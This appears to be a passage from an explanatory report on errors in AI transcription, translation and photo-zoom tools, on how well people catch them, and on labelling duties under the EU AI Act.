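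Participants decided which sentences a professional should translate again. A language model, not the participant, then answered the question from the English text, so participants could not rely on their own general knowledge. A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence sent back. In a four-sentence passage, each request took off 3 points, so a correct answer earned nothing if all four were sent back. Participants lost 6 points for a wrong answer.

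The researchers had selected 11 passages in which a translation error made the model answer wrongly, and 5 without such an error. If every passage had four sentences and each faulty passage needed one correction, simple strategies would have had these results:

| Strategy | Correct answers | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every translation | 31% | −6 |
| Send back every sentence | 100% | 0 |
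| Send back only the faulty sentences | 100% | 159 |
| Average participant | 68% | 45 |

Participants did much better than they would have by trusting or distrusting everything, but they were far from reliably identifying which sentences were wrong. They knew the game was about finding errors, so people probably do worse in ordinary use.

Practice helped participants who knew some French. Fluent and intermediate speakers improved over the 16 rounds, and the intermediate speakers improved fastest, perhaps because the fluent ones did well from the start. People with basic French improved less in accuracy. They learned that the translations contained errors but not where to find them, and their scores fell because they sent back more sentences to avoid the penalty.

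The game also rewarded good decisions and penalised bad ones, which everyday use rarely does. Vase (2025), in *The Lack of Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, followed three clinicians at a Danish hospital in 2022. They had been correcting their dictation software for more than five years to train it, but could not see how often it made mistakes. Vase counted corrections to between 5.4% and 7.5% of their words. The developer reported over 95% accuracy for the department, but the software started each user at 100% and subtracted only the errors that the user corrected. A medical secretary said a figure of 97% might just mean "a physician who does not correct much". *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, reports that independent tests of medical speech recognition have found more errors than users perceived.

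### What a transcript adds

A third of the participants in the French game also saw Whisper's transcript of the French. Another third saw highlights on suspect passages, a kind of warning that the next section discusses. The transcript raised the average score only from 46.9 to 49.8, but the effect differed greatly between groups:

| Knowledge of French | Average score without transcript | Average score with transcript |
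|---|---|---|
| Basic | 39.6 (5 people) | 34.0 (4 people) |
| Intermediate | 30.0 (5 people) | 56.7 (6 people) |
| Fluent | 71.0 (5 people) | 54.2 (5 people) |

The transcript probably helped the intermediate speakers because they could read French that they could not follow by ear. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers listened less carefully when they had a transcript. But each group had only four to six people, so one or two unusual participants could change the pattern. Without a transcript, the intermediate speakers scored below those with basic French, which is hard to explain except by chance. The researchers tested the transcript's effect statistically only among intermediate speakers, where the gain was significant.

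Checking a translation against a transcript from the same model can also miss errors. If Whisper misrecognizes a word, both may contain the same mistake, and their agreement will then reassure the reader.

### Why awkward wording is a poor guide

Participants learned most easily to recognize errors from incomplete or unnatural English and from noisy or ambiguous sounds. When asked what signs of error they had learned to look for, they most often mentioned unnaturally literal translation. Errors linked to the topic were the hardest to anticipate. Whisper translated the sports passages worse than the science passages, but few participants seem to have used this pattern.

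Awkward wording was a useful sign of errors partly because the researchers had deliberately included incomplete and unnatural translations. It does not help readers catch invented content that reads well. For example, a reader looking for clumsy Dutch would have missed the sentence that named North Korea.

A reader who checks only the sentences that read awkwardly can end up with more errors after switching to a more accurate translation program. Suppose the older program mistranslates 10 sentences in 100, and 8 of those read awkwardly. The reader misses 2 errors. If the newer program mistranslates 5 sentences in 100 but only 1 of those reads awkwardly, the reader misses 4. Experience with the older program would make this worse, because the reader learned from it that smooth sentences are usually right.

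### Planted errors in translations

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted errors in translations and counted how many of 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington caught them. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. Each of her four messages appeared in Spanish with an English translation. The visitors rated the translation, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and said how confident they were.

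The second and third translations contained errors. Some visitors saw clumsy English that did not affect the choice of picture, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a message about a string instrument. Others saw a harmless change of meaning, and a third group saw a misleading change. In one misleading example, the woman had stepped on letters in many languages, but the translation began with "Write letters". One picture showed letters on a floor, and the other showed a wall of sticky notes.

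Visitors who knew Spanish well rated all three kinds of error lower than correct translations. Those with some Spanish rated only the clumsy English lower. The 63 visitors with no Spanish did not rate any kind of error significantly lower, even though clumsy English can be noticed without knowing Spanish. That group is small once divided among the three kinds of error, so some may well have noticed something. The misleading errors made people with little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often.

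Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices but followed the translation anyway, which is evidence against the idea that people treat translation software as a faithful converter. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translation because they could not evaluate it and had nothing else to use. That is persuasive, although the task also left them little choice, since they had to pick one of the pictures and could not ask anyone for help.

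Visitors also judged the tool partly by its style. On a five-point scale, their willingness to use it again averaged 2.81 after harmless clumsy errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 3.00 after harmless changes of meaning. These differences are small. Clumsy English that did not affect the task put visitors off about as much as an error that sent them to the wrong picture.

Access to some version of the meaning can make a large difference. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency department instructions. All the doctors first judged the sentences without help. Then 35 of them saw each Chinese sentence translated back into English by the same software, and 30 saw an automatic quality label. These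 are the results for three translations that bilingual doctors had rated as high-risk or life-threatening:

| Subject of the sentence | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality label |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting epilepsy drugs | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | 91% | 37% |

When the researchers weighted the doctors' decisions by confidence, back-translation did not significantly improve them overall. It helped the doctors recognise bad translations but made them worse at recognising good ones, so they may just have become more suspicious. The experiment used a version of Google Translate from several years ago, and a newer system's errors might be harder to notice in the back-translation.

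*Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) reports that ordinary users often resort to back-translation, although experts disagree about its soundness. Translating the text back can introduce a new error, or repair the original one so that the English looks right while the foreign text remains wrong. A generative model's language prior makes such a repair quite plausible. In an earlier experiment that Mehandru and colleagues cite, back-translation made people much more confident in their translations without improving the translations.

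### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Doctors can fail to deal adequately with errors in AI drafts even in their own language and field, where the task should be easier. Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area in 2025. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately.

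This was a small simulation, and the drafts were replies to patients. A doctor reviewing an AI scribe's note has also heard the conversation, which should help them catch errors. But Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that the published evidence does not show whether clinicians catch errors in AI-written notes, or even whether they review them. They propose planting errors in notes of simulated consultations to measure how well clinicians catch them.

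For images and autocomplete, none of the studies described earlier measured how often people notice invented content.

### Users who distrust and check

Many users check the output, and some find a lot to correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who used AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. In answer to another question, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* said of AI notes, "It's not at the level that you could trust it solely."

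Records of edits confirm that clinicians change clinical content as well as style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes from a Californian hospital system. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, while only 7% involved changes of tone or certainty. In one case, a clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 milligrams.

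Some of these edits added detail to a draft that was already correct. The researchers also sampled only edited notes, so the study shows which errors clinicians catch but not which they miss. Frequent editing also does not guarantee a better document. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors supervised an experimental system that interviewed patients and drafted notes. They often edited the drafts, mostly to shorten or refine them, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care.

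The most favourable result for human review comes from notes produced by speech recognition. In a study cited in *For the record*, review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This benefit may not carry over to invented sentences and omissions, which are harder to spot than misheard words.

### Automation bias, time and access to the source

Researchers often blame missed errors on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and disregard evidence against it. This is a good explanation only when people have the means to find the error. It does not explain why a museum visitor who knows no Spanish misses a translation error, because that visitor has hardly any evidence to disregard.

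*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly, respectively. All the radiologists could see the mammograms, so lack of access to the source cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

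These figures do not transfer directly to transcripts or translations. Judging a mammogram is much harder than checking a name against a clear scan, which takes only a glance. The simulated system was also wrong far more often than a useful product would be. The review adds that the studies it found had not directly tested whether fluent AI text worsens automation bias, although this is plausible.

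An inaccurate transcript can change what people hear in unclear audio. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, used a covert recording from a real murder trial. The court had admitted a police transcript to help it understand the recording, but earlier research had found that the transcript was inaccurate and strongly influenced what listeners heard. Fraser gave listeners an invented phrase that only vaguely fitted the sounds, and a very high proportion heard it in the recording. People produced the false text in this case, but false text from software could mislead listeners in the same way.

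Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, found that listeners' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had heard correctly. This undermines the legal safeguards the paper discusses, which rely on lawyers and judges becoming confident that they can hear the words in a transcript.

The effect probably depends on how closely the false text resembles the sound. *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* found that distorted speech seemed clearest after matching text, less clear after partly matching text and least clear after text that did not match. Replaying a recording should therefore expose a "thanks for watching" that Whisper added during silence, but it may seem to confirm a plausible but wrong transcription of a mumbled word. Someone who listens before reading the transcript can form an independent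 impression.

Lack of time is a simpler explanation. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. The social workers who spent two minutes looking for glaring errors may have understood the risk but not had time to check more carefully.

The Romanian survey shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Regular users said they checked an average of 70% of AI drafts line by line, and 64% had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Trust may have made them careless, or they may have sensibly concentrated on documents where an error would matter. Stoiacovici and colleagues asked about trust and checking at the same time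 and relied on people's own estimates, so their results fit either explanation.

Lack of access to the source is the best-supported explanation for missed translation errors, because people who could read the original or a back-translation caught far more of the serious ones. For errors missed in notes in the reader's own language, automation bias and lack of time are both plausible explanations. None of these experiments varied the time available, so they cannot show how many of the missed errors readers would have caught with more time. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the guidance nevertheless relies on checking by the clinician as its central safeguard.

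## Labels, confidence marks and keeping the original

How well people can check an output depends partly on what the tool shows them. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phones, launched in August 2025, are the most complete commercial example of a design that helps people check. Their camera can add generated detail to a distant scene, but it also labels the result and keeps the version without that detail.

### How the Pixel 10 Pro fills in a distant scene

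Earlier Pixel phones improved long-range photographs by combining several frames. The camera shifts slightly between frames, so each one records slightly different points in the scene, and the extra detail comes from light that reached the sensor. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom* (2025) contrasts this method with Pro Res Zoom (which Google now calls Pro Zoom), which begins beyond 30x magnification and reaches 100x.

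Pro Res Zoom uses a diffusion model. During training, software adds more and more random noise to pictures, and the model learns to reverse the process. An image generator starts from pure noise, but the Pixel's model starts from the blurred crop and adds the kind of detail that similar shapes usually had in its training pictures. Many diffusion models refine a picture over many steps, but this one takes a single step and runs entirely on the phone. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* says the model uses the few shapes and colours available, then "fills in the rest of the missing information".

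The model has to supply more detail when the crop contains less. Android Authority's *The first Pixel 10 Pro Res Zoom samples show up online* (2025) describes a 100x sample in which the lettering on a video-game display did not resemble the English alphabet, and another sample in which a passenger jet had an engine that was not attached to its wing. A cityscape at 30x looked much better. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* recommends Pro Res Zoom for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks.

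When the phone detects a person, Pro Res Zoom enhances everything around them with the diffusion model and leaves the person alone, according to Johnson (2025), in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*. Google's representatives told PetaPixel, for *Google Pixel 10 Series Hands-On* (2025), that a "different enhancement algorithm" handles people. Android Authority showed why people are treated differently by running another diffusion upscaler eight times on one small picture of a face, with identical settings. The eyes, eyebrows and hairline came out differently each time. Excluding people from the diffusion model would have prevented the kind of harm that followed the three shootings, but only if the phone detected the person. Detection is presumably hardest when the figure is tiny and blurred.

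The phone saves the enhanced picture alongside the original, so a photographer who doubts a detail can compare the two. This doesn't help someone who receives only the enhanced picture.

### Credentials on every photograph

For recipients, Google relies on content credentials, which are signed data attached to a file that record how it was made and edited. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe Google's version, which works roughly as follows:

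1. The phone's security chip creates a pair of cryptographic keys for a single photograph.
2. A Google server checks that the request comes from the genuine camera app on a genuine phone, and certifies the key.
3. The chip signs the photograph together with a record of how the phone made it.
4. A program that opens the file checks the signature, and the check fails if anybody has altered the picture or the record.

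The phone labels every JPEG photograph, not just those that involve generative AI. According to IPTC, a body that sets standards for data attached to news photographs, it labels an ordinary shot "computational capture", a term that covers the usual merging of several exposures. Pro Res Zoom pictures get a label saying they were edited with AI tools.

That label has the same wording whether the model removed grain from a wall or invented the lettering on a sign. It gives the recipient a reason to doubt the picture but does not show which part to doubt.

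### The implied truth effect

Google marks ordinary photographs because of the implied truth effect. If only AI pictures have labels, people may assume that an unlabeled picture is authentic, even though it may come from a tool that doesn't add labels. Lynch and Hanna therefore propose dividing media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it.

The best-known evidence concerns news headlines. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed true and false headlines to 5,271 people online. Warnings on some false headlines made people believe those headlines slightly less, but people believed the unmarked false headlines more than a control group that saw no warnings. In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would share, and adding a verification mark to some true headlines eliminated the effect.

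When a platform labels some AI-edited pictures, it is partly reasonable for viewers to trust the unlabelled ones more. Suppose 20 of 100 photographs contain AI edits and the platform labels 10 of them. Of the 90 unlabelled photographs, 10 contain AI edits, or 11%. A viewer is therefore right to lower their suspicion of unlabelled pictures from 20% to 11%, but a viewer who lowers it to zero will miss all 10 edited ones.

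The second headline experiment supports Google's decision to mark ordinary photographs, but its participants saw the marks beside the headlines. Lynch and Hanna say that Google Photos shows credentials in its "About" panel, which a viewer has to open. There is also a risk in marking ordinary photographs. Most cameras in use attach no credentials, so for years many genuine photographs will have no proof of their origin, and people who learn to look for that proof may come to distrust them.

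### One more algorithm, or an illustration

Isaac Reynolds, the product manager for the Pixel camera, does not see Pro Res Zoom as a break with earlier photography. Phone cameras have long used algorithms to improve detail, and the algorithms produce artefacts that engineers later remove. "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts," Reynolds told Johnson, adding that a diffusion model is "pretty good at killing the artifacts".

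The writer John Scalzi, quoted in Six Colors' *When your camera's zoom is an AI illustration* (2025), says the software makes up details that seem reasonable. Scalzi considers the result a picture or an illustration based on a photo, no more a real photo than a cartoon version would be. In one of Scalzi's samples, the software turned an octagonal stop sign into a round one.

Reynolds is right that no phone photograph is unprocessed sensor data, and Scalzi's cartoon comparison goes too far, since the buildings in many of these pictures are in the right place. But a smear or halo shows the viewer where the processing failed, much as a garbled word does in older OCR. When a diffusion model replaces the smear with a plausible texture, the viewer loses that sign of the failure.

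In *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, Bhutani (2026) photographed a distant stone building in good light and could read the lettering over the entrance. But the camera also added a faint pattern to the window panes, and Bhutani found on closer inspection that the real panes had none. In a dim room, it rendered the text on a can as gibberish. Few people would trust the gibberish, but someone who had never seen the building would have little reason to question the panes.

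Some owners did not realise that their phones generated detail. In August 2026, after a partial lunar eclipse, new Pixel 11 Pro owners posted strikingly crisp pictures of the moon and praised the camera, and other users mocked them. Kellen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature*, concludes that many of the owners did not know how the phone had made the pictures. Forum posts cannot show how common this was, but they suggest that a label in a details panel can fail like Xerox's notice on a page for administrators, because people who are happy with a picture have no reason to look for a warning.

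### What later phones do and what sharing removes

Apple chose a different method for the iPhone 18 Pro, released in September 2026. In Reference mode, the sensor signs the data it captures, and Apple's servers turn that data into a reference image that nobody can alter. Apple (2026) compares this image to a digital negative, and the Photos app can show it beside the main picture. A second picture is more useful than a label for finding invented detail because viewers can see where the two pictures differ.

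Apple Reference Image has a narrow scope. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that users have to turn it on. It works only with the main camera, according to The News International's *Apple says iPhone 18 Pro's camera beats Android security* (2026), so it does not cover telephoto shots. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) adds that Apple restricted the launch in China and the European Union. Developers cited in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) also objected that someone could photograph a fake picture on a screen and get a genuine signature.

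The recipient of a photo from any phone sees its credentials only if every program along the way preserves them and the last one displays them. A screenshot removes them because it creates a new file, as Johnson points out. IPTC notes that Google did not copy the description into the older data fields that many photo programs read, so only software that supports C2PA can display it.

Platforms are still building their part of this chain. *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026) reports that TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, but membership does not ensure that credentials survive an upload. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram is giving creators more responsibility for labelling their AI images and videos. Instagram would have less need to rely on creators if the files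 reliably carried this information. Platforms will have more reason to preserve it as laws begin to require such marks.

Credentials can also reveal too much about the person who made a file. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) relays a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker wants to leak footage anonymously, but her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country during installation. Google avoids one version of this risk by using each key only once, so nobody can link two photographs by their keys, but the standard also allows less careful designs.

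### Confidence scores on words

Marks in the output could show people which parts to check. Many speech recognisers give each word a confidence score from 0 to 1, and an editing program can underline words that score below a threshold.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested how well confidence scores identify wrong words. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine speech recognisers, including Whisper and systems from Amazon and Google. They marked words that scored below a confidence threshold, which they chose for each transcript to best separate right words from wrong ones. Depending on the recogniser, 41 to 55% of the marked words were wrong, and the marks covered 36 to 64% of all the wrong words.

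Marking Whisper's low-confidence words caught 54% of the wrong words, and 48% of the marked words were wrong. In a transcript with 40 wrong words, marks with that accuracy would catch about 22, miss about 18, and also flag about 23 correct words. Real products would do worse, because finding the best threshold required the correct transcript, which they don't have. Missing words have no confidence score, so no threshold can reveal an omission.

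The researchers then asked 36 German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings. Each person worked once without marks, once with about 4% of the words underlined and once with 13 to 21% underlined:

| Marks | Reduction in word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| About 4% of words | 48% |
| 13 to 21% of words | 45% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the sparser marks did affect what people edited. The odds that a participant changed an error were 2.6 times higher if it was underlined. The total number of corrections hardly changed, so the marks probably drew attention away from errors that weren't underlined. Ten of the sixteen participants who commented on the marks found the underlining irritating.

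Participants could not pause or replay the audio, so a mark might help more if an editor could click on it and listen again. Kuhn and colleagues expect little improvement even then, because the marks would still miss about half of the errors.

### Why a model can be confident about invented words

A confidence score usually comes from the probability that the model gave the word, and that probability depends on the text already written as well as on the sound. Suppose a recogniser processes silence and gives "thanks" a probability of 0.40. Once that word is in the transcript, "for" might get 0.95 and "watching" 0.98, because the phrase is so common. With a threshold of 0.70, close to the best average value for Whisper, only "thanks" gets a mark. If the product gives the whole phrase a single score by taking the geometric mean, the result is

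(0.40 × 0.95 × 0.98)^(1/3) ≈ 0.72

and nothing gets a mark. The two invented words that follow score highly because they fit the first invented word.

The score therefore combines evidence from the source with the model's expectations, and does not show how much each contributed. On the invoice with the missing digit, the model gave 90% confidence to an 8 that was not visible. Modern recognisers also tend to be overconfident. Developers can rescale the scores to match the real error rate on familiar recordings. Invention is most likely on unfamiliar recordings, however, and Kuhn and colleagues note that high scores on these are harder to correct.

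### Highlighting uncertain code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that marks can help if they predict something other than the model's own uncertainty. The experiment gave 30 programmers an AI assistant that completed their code. It compared completions with no highlights, with highlights on the least probable tokens, and with highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit.

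Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over plain completions, which matches the result for transcripts. Programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked the tokens most likely to need editing, and they preferred this version.

Probability is a poor guide in code because a programmer can often write the same thing in several ways. A model may give "total" and "sum" similar probabilities as names for a variable, and both would work. An invented package name can also have a high probability, which may be why many of the names that Spracklen and colleagues collected reappeared on repeated runs. To predict edits, a supplier needs records of what people change. Companies that sell AI note-takers could record clinicians' corrections to drafts, but marks based on those corrections would miss the kinds of errors that clinicians usually overlook.

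### Tools that decline to answer

A tool can also leave a gap where it is likely to be wrong, but simply asking it to do so often fails. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) gave two small vision-language models questions about text in pictures and told them to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain. One, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered almost every question in the broad OCRBench v2 test and got more than half of them wrong.

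The researchers got better results from the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They recorded these numbers while the model answered questions with known answers, then trained a small classifier for each layer to predict whether the answer was right. The tool declined to give a new answer if most of the five best classifiers predicted that it was wrong. The clearest signals usually came from the middle layers rather than the final layers that produce the output. Borodin and colleagues found a similar signal inside Whisper.

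The published scores make it possible to work out what happened to every 100 questions from OCRBench v2. The last row shows a simpler method, which asks the model five times and declines if the answers differ too much:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined but would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 44 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers on internal states | 32 | 9 | 59 | 12 |
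| Agreement among five answers | 14 | 2 | 84 | 30 |

The classifiers removed 47 wrong answers but also 12 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, then answering everything scores 44 − 56c, the classifiers score 32 − 9c and the cautious third method scores 14 − 2c. Answering everything is best if c is below about 0.26, the classifiers are best between 0.26 and about 2.6, and the third method is best above that. A search index can tolerate many wrong words, so its c is near 0.26, while c for a drug dose is far above 2.6.

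These figures come from test questions similar to those used to train the classifiers. Classifiers trained on questions about charts, maps and web pages made the right decision in 76% of cases on that material but in only 50% on OCRBench v2. Those trained on the more varied OCRBench v2 averaged 67% on the other tests. A supplier would therefore need varied training material, and a customer would need to test the tool on their own documents. The test also allowed the tool to refuse a whole answer, whereas a transcript needs a gap at the right word.

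### Links, recordings and literal modes

An AI note-taker could link each sentence of a note to the part of the recording that supports it. The speech recogniser already estimates when each word was spoken, so the software could store those times and play the passage when a clinician clicks on the sentence. Checking a 20-sentence note, with ten seconds of audio per sentence, would take a little over three minutes, compared with 15 minutes to replay a 15-minute consultation.

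A clinician who played the linked passage would hear at once that it didn't support an invented referral. The link would also expose a misattributed remark, but not an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. A model also has to choose the passage, and it could pick one that only mentions the same subject. If the speech is mumbled, a clinician who has just read the sentence may hear what it led them to expect, as Fraser's listeners did with the murder recording.

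Links to a recording work only as long as somebody keeps it. Nabla deletes the audio, and there are privacy reasons for doing so. A consultation includes remarks that no doctor would put in a note, often about relatives who never agreed to be recorded, and a leak would expose the patient's own voice. Patients may also say less if they know the clinic keeps everything. These are good reasons not to keep recordings indefinitely, but not to delete them before the clinician has checked the note. A clinic could keep the audio for a few weeks after sign-off and limit access to people who need to resolve a doubt about the note. Someone who discovered a false statement in their file years later would still have no recording to check it against.

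A literal mode tries to prevent additions rather than help people find them. Google Translate's Classic mode, which kept translating questions that Advanced mode answered, works as one in practice, and Apple's Reference mode does something similar for photographs. For OCR, an instruction not to correct anything only partly worked in the tests by Lee and colleagues, so a mode labelled "literal" could still change the text. A supplier would do better to switch to a different kind of program, or to measure and publish how many misspellings the tool preserves. Users also have to know when they need the mode, and those who do not realise that a tool rewrites its source will not look for a setting that stops it.

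### Which practices change what people do

The best evidence is for showing people the source in a form they can understand. In an experiment by Mehandru and colleagues, back-translation helped doctors catch dangerous translations far more often than a quality label did, but it made them worse at recognising good ones. The next best evidence is for highlighting the code that programmers are likely to edit, which changed both how fast they worked and what they edited, though in a single study of 30 people.

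Warning labels rank lower because they reduced belief in false headlines only slightly, with the side effect on unlabeled headlines, and had no measurable effect against slanted writing assistants. Highlights based on a model's raw confidence rank below them because they changed which errors people corrected without reducing the number that remained. Content credentials on photographs rank last among the practices already in wide use. The anecdotes about the eclipse pictures suggest that people overlook them, and no controlled test has yet shown that they make viewers check a picture.

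Refusal is hard to place in this order because it removes a doubtful answer before anyone sees it. How much it helps still depends on whether people look up the missing word or guess it. Links to the audio are untested in the same sense, but they resemble the practice with the best evidence. The test with planted errors that Raka and colleagues propose would suit them well. Researchers could give half of the clinicians links to the recording and count how many errors each group catches.

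## How European law and American courts classify conversion tools

How the law classifies a conversion tool can determine whether its supplier has to label the output. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark images, video, audio and text that their AI systems generate or manipulate. Providers are the companies and public bodies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer or use it under their own name. The marks must be readable by software, and providers must give people a way to detect them. Providers can use techniques such as content credentials or hidden watermarks. A visible label is optional, so a reader may learn of the mark only by running a check.

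The article exempts AI systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting and prosecuting crime. It does not mention transcription or translation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the exemptions.

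By standard editing, the Commission means preparing existing content for publication or distribution, with small changes to grammar, readability, quality or format and no new content. An edit goes further than this if it materially changes the meaning, style or intent. The exemption for minor alterations requires an assessment of each case, which takes into account the format, the type of medium and any change in style or meaning. The Commission then gives examples:

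| Output | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Transcription of a conversation | No mark |
| Translation of a text | No mark |
| Conversion from one format to another | No mark |
| Sharpening, rescaling a video clip, or filling in pixels for clarity | No mark |
| Reconstruction of medical images within a medical device | No mark |
| Summary of a text | Mark |
| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Mark |
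| Adding or removing objects or people in a way that changes the meaning, or substantially altering a face | Mark |

OCR is not on the list, but it is presumably a format conversion. The Commission also treats source code and very short outputs, such as single words, as outside Article 50(2), which exempts some autocomplete. If a coding assistant invents a software package, the line of code does not have to be marked. The marking duty does apply to whole sentences that an assistant adds to an essay, because they are generated text and the duty covers text that mixes human and AI writing.

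### Where an AI note-taker falls

The European Commission does not require providers to mark content with only minor alterations, even if the same system also generates content. The provider of an AI note-taker therefore does not have to mark the transcript, but does have to mark the note the tool then writes, because the note is a summary.

The note very probably needs a mark, because the two exceptions a supplier could cite are unlikely to cover it. The Commission excludes internal analytical systems that extract and structure data, but only if they do not summarise it, and a note-taker selects and rewrites what people said. The Commission also excuses some business software if its output is strictly technical and stays with a fixed group of professionals inside the organisations that supply and use it. A clinical note or a child-protection record is hardly technical in that sense, and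 people outside the organisation often read it.

People commonly call the whole product a transcription tool, so a buyer could easily assume that the exemption covers all of it. A correctly marked note can also lose its mark if a worker copies the text into a case system by hand, as social workers in Dumfries and Galloway do, because any data attached to the original file isn't copied with the text.

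### Why transcripts and translations might not need marks

The Commission has good reasons for exempting transcripts and translations. It says Article 50(2) is meant to help people distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content and verify its origin. When software transcribes a minister's speech, the words are still the minister's. Marking the transcript as AI-generated could make people doubt that the minister gave the speech, or help the minister deny it.

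Marking every transcript would also do little to help readers find errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 machine transcripts contain an invented sentence, and all 1,000 carry the same mark. A reader who detects the mark knows only that the transcript has a 5% chance of containing an invention. Readers might soon ignore the marks, since most would be on transcripts without inventions.

Whether an alteration is substantial depends on the case, so an authority could still find that a product that regularly rewrote people's statements fell outside the exemption, whatever its supplier called it.

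### The assumption that conversion preserves meaning

The Commission justifies its entry for transcriptions, which also covers speech aids for people with disabilities, on the grounds that "they do not alter semantically the meaning of the content". This reason is weak because a careful reader still needs to check whether it is true of a given transcript. Whisper altered the meaning when it added a killing to a remark about an umbrella, as did Meta's translation when it turned a minister's condolences into a report of his own death. Both would count as substantial alterations under the Commission's general test.

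A provider can't apply that test to each output because it doesn't know which transcripts are unfaithful. If it did, it could correct them. It has to decide for the product as a whole, and the Commission's list supports not marking. The case-by-case assessment is therefore unlikely to lead providers to mark the unfaithful transcripts.

Image tools have the same problem. When a user asks a model to sharpen a video frame, the output is exempt if the model only sharpens it, but needs a mark if the model adds a gun. A provider can avoid distinguishing the two cases by marking every output, as Google does with photographs from its Pixel phones.

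Marks on all transcripts would also be more useful than the calculation above suggests. A machine can make errors that a person would have little reason to make, such as thanking viewers during a silence. An archivist deciding which of several thousand transcripts to check against the recordings would therefore want to know which ones a machine had written.

On balance, the exemption is defensible for a mark meant to identify synthetic content, although the reason given for transcripts is too broad. Buyers should not treat it as an official finding that these tools are faithful.

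### Other duties and the legal force of the guidelines

The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and it could reject any of the European Commission's examples. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's web page summarising the guidelines, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, as does the EU's AI Office for the systems it supervises.

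A tool that needs no mark must still comply with other laws. EU consumer law prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics, which could apply to a supplier that sells consumers a generative recogniser as a word-for-word recorder. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. If a note-taking tool puts an invented suicide risk in somebody's file, the organisation has to correct it, whether or not the note carried a mark.

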